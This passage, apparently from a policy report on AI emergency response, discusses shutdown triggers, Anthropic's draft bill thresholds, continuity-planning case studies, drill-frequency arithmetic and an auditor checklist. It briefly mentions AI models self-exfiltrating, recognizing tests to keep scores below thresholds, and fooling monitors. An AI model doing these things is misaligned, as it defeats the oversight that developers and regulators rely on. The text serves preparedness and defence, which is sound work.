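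Policies based on capability thresholds can prompt action before any harm occurs, but they treat each type of hazard separately. Mengesha points out that they have no explicit trigger for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, or for a cyberattack that undermines safety in biology labs. They also mainly control deployment, so they are poorly suited to an emergency during testing.

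Companies write these commitments themselves and can weaken them. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. California now requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic says will prevent companies from quietly abandoning such practices later. The law makes changes harder to hide, but companies can still choose weak triggers.

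OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is closer to what an emergency needs, because its trigger is an incident instead of a test score.

### The casualty threshold in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (The Next Web) reports that Anthropic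 had earlier proposed a looser test, a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

The FRONTIER Act has the same casualty and damage figures, so critics concentrated on how hard it would be to get a court order to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

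In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the government must be able to block a model first and debate the decision afterward, because some AI disasters would be permanent. He quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft bill's thresholds came from California law and that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. Cimino agreed that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's limits on state law.

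The action threshold supports the critics' view of the standard of proof. After two alarms in the running example, the chance of a real emergency is 45%, so a judge who required the danger to be more likely than not would refuse a shutdown worth $9 billion on average. Courts can still protect companies from abuse, but they should ask whether the evidence justifies the specific order, given its cost.

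The arithmetic is a weaker argument for lowering the casualty and damage figures for all responses. If a model were certain to do $1 billion of damage, a $2 billion shutdown would cost more than it saved. A $50 million restriction that prevented all the damage would be worth its cost even if the probability of that damage were only 5%. The draft uses a single threshold for both, but a law could set a low threshold for small restrictions and a higher one for complete shutdowns.

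The draft could also delay a warning. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. If an evaluator noticed the danger in the first week of a month-long assessment, the department might not hear about it for more than three weeks.

### Measurable triggers or judgment

Measurable triggers are quick to apply and leave officials less room for political abuse. However, a company can game them by testing less often or by reporting one large incident as several small ones. A model that recognizes a test can keep its score below the limit. A fixed threshold can also exclude important events. For example, a threshold of $1 billion in actual damage would have missed the July attack.

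People can notice a danger that nobody wrote into a rule, but they are bad at watching for rare events. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes research showing that observers miss more signals as the signals get rarer and the watch gets longer. Operators also check an automated system less as it becomes more reliable. Airports counter the rarity of real weapons by showing screeners fake images of them on their X-ray screens. People can also be slow to act for ordinary reasons, such as a manager not wanting to interrupt valuable work.

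Measurable triggers and human judgment can make up for each other's weaknesses. When a trigger starts a small automatic halt, the system should stay paused until a named person gives a written reason for canceling it. Staff should also be able to start the same halt without a trigger when something looks wrong. Whoever decides on a more disruptive step should have at least two different kinds of evidence.

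The cheapest steps require very little evidence. Suppose pausing one test run costs $10,000 and would save $25 million on average in a real emergency, a thousandth of what the full shutdown saves. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 0.04%. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff needed only a slight suspicion to justify pausing the test run while they investigated.

### Agreeing on a response without agreeing on the risk

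Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI emergency differ by a factor of 100 or more. This matters less than it seems in the running example, because each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an emergency by 90, so about one more alarm makes up for a starting estimate that is 100 times lower.

| Monthly chance before any alarm | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 89% | 99.9% |
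| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% | 98.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 7.5% | 88% |

After one alarm, the most optimistic of these three people would do nothing and the other two would take the partial step. After two, all three would support at least the partial step. After three, all three would choose the shutdown. They could write the responses to two and three alarms into a plan today without resolving their disagreement.

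The people deciding would still have to agree on how reliable the alarms are and what each step costs. Someone who thinks a dangerous system would fool every monitor will not want to wait for three alarms, and no number of alarms will persuade someone who is certain that an emergency can't happen. Requiring all three alarms also means missing more emergencies. If each alarm catches 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all three will sound in only about 73% of them.

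Mengesha argues that organizations can disclose how they would respond even if they can't agree on probabilities. Under the proposal, a public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had committed to it. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts among the plans. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if their trigger was met and they failed to act.

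If plans were disclosed, a cloud provider could learn that a developer was relying on it to switch off servers within an hour. Disclosure would also reveal who planned to do nothing. Mengesha cites experiments with climate games in which players who wanted to cooperate stopped doing so when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay. Knowing one another's plans might reduce that problem, but nobody has tried a registry of such plans for AI, and companies have reasons to keep theirs vague. A precise trigger limits their freedom to respond to competitors, and a badly chosen one can cause false alarms that damage their credibility.

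The dispute over Anthropic's draft shows that agreeing on a trigger isn't enough either. Anthropic and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act chose the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but they disagreed about how quickly the government should be able to act and who should have to prove what.

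## Keeping unused plans working

Agreeing on a trigger achieves little if the deputy has since left, the phone numbers are out of date and nobody remembers the procedure. The best evidence about plans that sit unused for years comes from continuity planning, because governments have tested their plans in exercises and real emergencies. Most of the exercises revealed serious faults, and officials often knew about a fault for years without fixing it.

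### The parts of a continuity plan

Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Continuity of Operations (COOP)* distinguishes continuity of operations, an organization's own effort to keep its essential work going, from continuity of government, which aims to preserve constitutional rule. An AI company or a regulator mainly needs the first kind. In 1999 FEMA, the US disaster agency, told federal agencies to plan for it under eight headings. Five of them apply directly to AI emergencies:

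- **Essential functions** are the tasks that must continue. This list comes first because it determines which staff, buildings and equipment the organization needs.
- **An order of succession** names the people who take over if a leader is dead, missing or unreachable.
- **A delegation of authority** gives those people the legal power to make particular decisions, and states when that power begins and ends.
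- **An alternate site** is somewhere the organization can work for up to 30 days if it loses its usual building.
- **Tests, training and exercises** show whether the other parts work.

The remaining headings are written procedures, communications and vital records. Succession and delegation are easy to confuse, but a deputy can be next in line for a job and still lack the authority to shut down a model that earns millions of dollars a day.

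GAO's *Continuity of Operations* (2004) examined 34 federal plans that were in force in October 2002, more than a year after the September 11 attacks. Five listed no essential functions, and the others listed from 3 to 399. One department listed writing speeches for its secretary as an essential function but left out nine of its ten programs with the greatest effect on the public.

The government already had a better list from 1999, when it was preparing its computers for the year 2000. It had identified high-impact programs, such as air traffic control and food stamps, and tested how they exchanged data with their partners. Three years later, the agencies ran 38 of these programs, but their continuity plans omitted 20 of them. More than three quarters of the plans also failed to fully identify what the agency needed from other organizations.

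FEMA reviewed the agencies' planning in 1999, but it did not check whether they had chosen the right functions or follow up regularly to see whether they had fixed their weaknesses. It agreed with GAO that it could do more and began preparing a government-wide exercise.

### The activation on September 11, 2001

On the morning of September 11, the White House activated its continuity plans. The Secret Service took Vice President Cheney to a bunker, helicopters carried congressional leaders to a protected site outside Washington, and President Bush flew to air bases in Louisiana and Nebraska. The alternate sites worked in that they gave people somewhere to go.

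Communications and authority worked much less well. According to the 9/11 Commission, Bush's calls to the White House shelter kept cutting off. The Pentagon set up a conference call but could not get the aviation regulator onto it until 10:17, 14 minutes after the last hijacked plane crashed. The official who finally joined had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to decision-makers.

Cheney also relayed permission to shoot down hijacked aircraft. Military commanders received it but did not pass it to the fighter pilots over Washington and New York, partly because they were unsure how the pilots should use it. Other pilots, who took off from a base near Washington, did have permission to fire, but they had received it through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command. An AI company could have the same problem if its chief executive approved a shutdown and the engineer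 who had to carry it out never heard about it.

PA Times' *The Federal Continuity Crisis* adds that the succession and continuity plans had not been designed for an attack of this kind, and that the military command system was still monitoring for Soviet bombers. A Congressional Research Service study of the attacks recommended using easily replaceable equipment and several communications providers with separate infrastructure.

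The government acted on some of this. It began rotating officials through secure sites outside Washington, and a 2007 presidential directive required agencies to be able to resume essential functions within 12 hours. But GAO's review shows that many agencies' plans had improved little a year after the attacks, even though hardly anyone could still have doubted that the danger was real.

### The first nationwide alert test

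The Emergency Alert System lets the president speak to the American public through radio and television stations. When the United States first tested the whole system in 2011, no president had ever used it. To send a message, FEMA contacts a few dozen main stations. Local stations repeat their broadcast, and other broadcasters and cable companies pick it up from the local stations.

*Strengthening the Emergency Alert System (EAS)* (2013), from the FCC, the federal communications regulator, explains that stations ran weekly and monthly tests and FEMA tested its connection to the main stations. But nobody had tested the whole system from top to bottom. The GAO had warned in 2007 that no rule required such a test.

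On November 9, 2011, about 82% of the 16,731 participants that filed usable reports received the test alert. Three main stations failed to broadcast it. A fault near the top of the chain also sent out a second set of alert tones, which garbled the sound at many stations and cut off the message at some.

The results varied widely by state. GAO's *Emergency Alerting* (2013) found that 100% of reporting broadcasters and cable operators in Delaware received the alert, but only 6% did in Oregon. Because Portland had no main station, much of Oregon depended on a public radio station that took the alert from a satellite feed. That station's equipment rejected the test's location code, which was for Washington, D.C., and ended the alert partway through. Elsewhere, some stations monitored the wrong source because their instructions were out of date.

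Even the 82% figure is uncertain, because 39% of broadcasters and cable operators still had not filed their compulsory reports by January 2013. But some failures came from the test itself, which lasted 30 seconds. One participant's equipment could not rebroadcast an alert shorter than 75 seconds.

FEMA soon repaired the three main stations and arranged better coverage for Oregon. Most other repairs were slower. In April 2013, GAO found that FEMA and the FCC had taken few steps to address the remaining problems and had set no date for another test. The next test took place in 2016, and that year Congress required one at least every three years.

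Repeated testing seems to have helped. The seventh test, in 2023, reached 96.6% of participants, up from 89.3% in 2021, according to TV Technology's *Nationwide EAS Test Numbers Improve*. But the 2021 test used only the broadcast chain, while FEMA started the 2023 alert through an internet-based format. The improvement is therefore poor evidence about the broadcast chain, which the country would need if the emergency had disabled the internet. Participants also reported more problems with their equipment's configuration, according to RBR's *EAS Test Report Released For October 2023 Event*.

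*FCC, FEMA Set First Nationwide EAS Test Since 2023* (Coats, 2026) reported the plan for an eighth nationwide EAS test, which took place on November 17, 2026. *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups* (Langan, 2026) described early reports as good. Participants have until January 4, 2027, to file detailed data, according to *FCC System Records Nov. 17 EAS Test as Conducted* (EconoTimes, 2026). It is too early to call the test a success because faults at individual stations appear mainly in those filings.

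### Northern Rock and Exercise Cygnus

In the years before the 2007 financial crisis, Britain's Treasury, central bank and financial regulator jointly rehearsed a bank failure. The rehearsals exposed two legal gaps. Britain had no special procedure for taking over a failing bank while keeping its customers' accounts open. The country's deposit insurance also gave savers a good reason to join a run, because it covered only 90% of savings between £2,000 and £35,000 and nothing above that. Officials discussed reforms but did not treat them as urgent.

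In September 2007, customers lined up outside branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, to withdraw their money. The chancellor stopped the run after three days by guaranteeing every deposit in the bank, a promise the government had to improvise. It nationalized Northern Rock the following February under a law that Parliament passed in three days. Parliament did not create a permanent procedure for failing banks until 2009. A parliamentary committee found that the three institutions had lacked clear leadership, which may also be why the rehearsals' findings led to no changes.

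Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, had a similar result on a larger scale. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) says that more than 950 people took part over three days in October 2016, including officials from the health department and 12 other departments. They acted out the seventh week of an outbreak that might infect half the population. The report concluded that Britain's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

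The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* says the government accepted all 22 of the exercise's recommendations and took action on every one. But evidence to Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 indicated that only eight were complete when the pandemic arrived. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had drawn staff away from the work. According to a briefing by NHS Providers, which represents health service organizations, a senior official told the inquiry that important parts of the program set up after Cygnus had not been a priority.

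Central government also kept the lessons secret from local councils, as Peters reported from the inquiry in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*. Councils run social care and much of local public health, so they would have had to carry out a large part of any plan.

Completing all 22 recommendations would have left another gap, because Cygnus assumed that a flu virus had already spread widely. The same official was unaware of any discussion of planning for self-isolation, border closures or mass quarantine. Officials did have general practice, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) includes a timeline of major exercises from 2003 to 2018. According to the summary in BCI's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry report*, the inquiry's criticisms include a failure to learn fully from these exercises.

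The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent body responsible for preparedness, according to REHIS, a Scottish environmental health institute. Britain held another large pandemic exercise in 2025. The UK government promises to track its responses to the inquiry on a dashboard. Officials can describe almost any recommendation as "taken forward", so the dashboard could help a great deal if it shows which commitments are unfinished.

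### Dollar swap lines in March 2020

Central banks' currency swap lines are the most successful of these cases. Many banks outside the United States borrow and lend in dollars, but their central banks can't create dollars. Under a swap line, the US Federal Reserve exchanges dollars for another central bank's currency, and that central bank lends the dollars to its local banks. The two central banks later reverse the exchange at the original rate, and the Federal Reserve receives interest.

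Dollar lending dried up in August 2007, but the Federal Reserve did not open the first swap lines to supply dollars to foreign central banks until December. Its lines with the central banks of Canada, England, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area became permanent in 2013.

The arrangement was therefore ready when investors rushed for dollars in March 2020. On March 15, the six central banks made the loans cheaper and added a longer repayment period of 84 days. Four days later, the Federal Reserve opened temporary lines with nine other central banks, and most of these lines could follow terms from 2008. By March 23, several of the central banks were offering dollars daily instead of weekly. Total use of the lines peaked at about $450 billion in May.

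The Federal Reserve was also buying huge amounts of government debt, so it is hard to tell how much of the later calm came from the swap lines. But the procedure for using them clearly worked. Several of the central banks had offered dollar loans every week for years, even when almost nobody wanted them, and the Federal Reserve ran small test transactions. When the standard terms proved too restrictive, the people who noticed had the authority to change them within days. By contrast, those running the Northern Rock rehearsals needed a new law to fix the problems they found, and those running Cygnus needed other departments and councils to act.

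The swap lines also had an easier task than most AI preparations would, because the 2020 crisis closely resembled the one the central banks had designed them for.

### How often to drill

Suppose that the illustrative shutdown procedure is 90% ready just after a drill and that readiness then decays at a rate of 0.5 a year, as staff leave and engineers change the systems:

readiness *t* years after a drill = 90% × e^(−0.5 × *t*)

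Readiness falls by about 39% over a year, from 90% to 55%. If the company drills every *T* years, its average readiness is:

average readiness = 90% × (1 − e^(−0.5 × *T*)) ÷ (0.5 × *T*)

In the running example, 50% readiness produced an average benefit of $25 million a year, so each percentage point of readiness is worth $0.5 million a year. The table assumes that each drill costs $1 million, and its amounts are in millions of dollars a year. All the figures are illustrative.

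| Time between drills | Average readiness | Readiness just before the next drill | Benefit | Cost of drills | Benefit minus drills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 47% | 20% | 23.3 | 0.3 | 23.0 |
| 1 year | 71% | 55% | 35.4 | 1.0 | 34.4 |
| 6 months | 80% | 70% | 39.8 | 2.0 | 37.8 |
| 3 months | 85% | 79% | 42.3 | 4.0 | 38.3 |
| 1 month | 88% | 86% | 44.1 | 12.0 | 32.1 |

Going from yearly to quarterly drills adds $6.9 million of benefit and costs $3 million. Going from quarterly to monthly adds only $1.8 million of benefit and costs another $8 million. With a drill every three years, the procedure is only 20% ready just before each drill. That is the minimum frequency for the Emergency Alert System and the interval the Covid-19 inquiry recommended.

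The original assumption of 50% readiness corresponds to a drill about every two years and eight months. If the other costs stayed the same, quarterly drills would raise the procedure's net value from $10 million to about $24 million a year.

When drills are fairly frequent, a simple formula gives roughly the best interval:

best interval in years ≈ √(2 × cost of a drill ÷ (decay rate × yearly benefit just after a drill))

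Here the best interval is √(2 × $1 million ÷ (0.5 × $45 million)), or about three and a half months. Because of the square root, a planner can be quite wrong about the inputs and still choose a sensible interval. If drills cost four times as much, the best interval only doubles.

A drill's cost should include the expected cost of an accident. If each drill had a 0.1% chance of accidentally causing the $2 billion company-wide shutdown, its cost would be $3 million, and drilling twice a year would be better than drilling quarterly. This risk is a strong reason to limit live drills to part of the system.

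The formula also assumes that every drill restores readiness to 90%, which happens only if staff fix the faults they find. If their repairs recover only half of the lost readiness each time, quarterly drills would produce average readiness of 76%. They would be worth $33.9 million after their cost, slightly less than yearly drills with complete repairs. A company with a long list of unrepaired faults should usually fix them before paying for more drills.

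Nobody knows the real decay rate for an AI shutdown procedure, but a company could estimate its own. If a surprise test one year after a successful drill found 11 of 20 steps still working, the result would fit the 0.5 rate fairly well. Different parts decay at different speeds. Someone can call every number on a contact list each month with little effort, while a full live drill might be worthwhile only quarterly. The 2011 alert test shows why those small checks can't replace the full drill. A major change, such as a move to a new cloud provider, should also prompt an unscheduled drill.

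### Why organizations neglect upkeep

Drilling looks like a good investment on these numbers, but politicians and managers have weak incentives to pay for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with how those counties voted in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

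The $15 figure depends on how long the protection lasts, so it is less certain than the voting result. Voters may also be less shortsighted than the study's title suggests. A family that receives a relief check knows the money helped, but few people can tell a useful preparedness program from a wasteful one. Whether or not voters are shortsighted, a politician gains more from responding generously to a disaster than from preventing some of the damage.

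Preparations that work can look like waste. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers before the year 2000. Very little went wrong, and many people decided the danger had been a myth. They had some evidence, since countries that spent much less also had few serious failures. But engineers had found and repaired real faults, and either good repairs or an exaggerated threat could explain the quiet New Year.

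A shutdown procedure may go unused for a manager's whole career, but drills produce results in ordinary years. A manager can report, for example, that staff stopped every server within 90 minutes in the last drill, found six faults, and have since repaired five. But a manager whose reputation depends on drills will be tempted to make them easy. Senior managers should therefore treat a discovered fault as a useful result and a repeated fault as a failure. Somebody outside the team should choose the scenario and, where safe, the time.

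The repair budget also needs to be separate from the budget for new products. Otherwise, managers will postpone repairs whenever the company is busy, which at a frontier developer is nearly always. Setting the money aside before each drill would make it harder for a company to decide, after finding a fault, that it can't afford to fix it.

### AI emergency plans in 24 countries

The broadest survey of national preparations is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, an organization based in China. It assesses 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and France, using public information up to August 31, 2026.

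About two thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks. Only about 40%, or nine or ten countries, had them for responding to incidents, coordinating agencies, restoring systems and reviewing incidents afterwards. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises.

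The 40% figure probably overstates how many countries have practiced. To count as having stable arrangements for incident response, a country needs an emergency plan that covers AI, some provision for coordination, recovery or review, and a record of either an exercise or a response to a real incident. A country that has responded to a real incident can qualify without ever holding an exercise. The standard for international cooperation is stricter because a country must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. But a cyber drill in which attackers use AI might count, and it would teach officials little about stopping a model that had escaped its developer's control.

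The survey may also miss plans that governments keep secret. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding no public evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove there isn't one.

Countries differ in their approaches. China's national emergency plan names AI security incidents, while Australia would handle them under its general crisis framework. Britain classes AI as a chronic risk, according to Mengesha and colleagues, which leaves few official routes for preparing for a sudden AI emergency. In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies.

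*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) recommended that the US government write contingency plans for AI, hold regular tabletop exercises with companies and nonprofits, and set up a way to review incidents afterward. With such a review process in place, a government team could have investigated the July 2026 attack without waiting for an invitation from OpenAI.

Qiao and colleagues suggest that countries learn from public health. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, an exercise that tested how countries share information, move staff and coordinate across borders during an outbreak. An AI version could start much smaller, for example with one night-time call between two countries' duty officers about an imaginary attack.

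### A checklist for auditors

An auditor should ask to see each item work, because an organization can write a convincing plan that it cannot carry out. The organization should immediately fix any failure in succession, authority or communications, since one such failure can stop the whole response.

| What to check | How to check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Essential functions | Compare the list with one drawn up independently by the people who depend on the organization | Dozens of functions with no ranking |
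| Dependencies | Ask each outside supplier whether it knows about its role in the plan | The supplier has never heard of the plan |
| Succession | Call the deputy at night without warning | Nobody answers, or the deputy has changed jobs |
| Delegated authority | Ask the deputy which systems they may shut down, and check the answer against a signed document | The deputy would first seek permission |
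| Alternate systems | Have responders work for an hour without the main network or the company's own AI models | They can't open the plan or reach the controls |
| Communications | Send a test message from the first alarm to the decision-maker, and from there to the engineer who would act | Staff have tested each link only separately |
| Vital records | Find the offline list of model copies, contacts and recovery keys, and verify a sample | Entries are missing or out of date |
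| Full drill | Read the timings from the last live drill and list the major changes since then | The last drill was over a year ago, or before a major change |
| Range of scenarios | Compare the last three exercises | All three rehearsed the same emergency |
| Repairs | Choose five old findings and test whether the faults are gone | Findings marked "in progress" have no owner or deadline |
| Sharing lessons | Ask the people who would carry out the plan what the last exercise found | Only senior managers have seen the results |
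| Upkeep budget | Find next year's money for drills and repairs, and who can cut it | The money depends on there being some left over |
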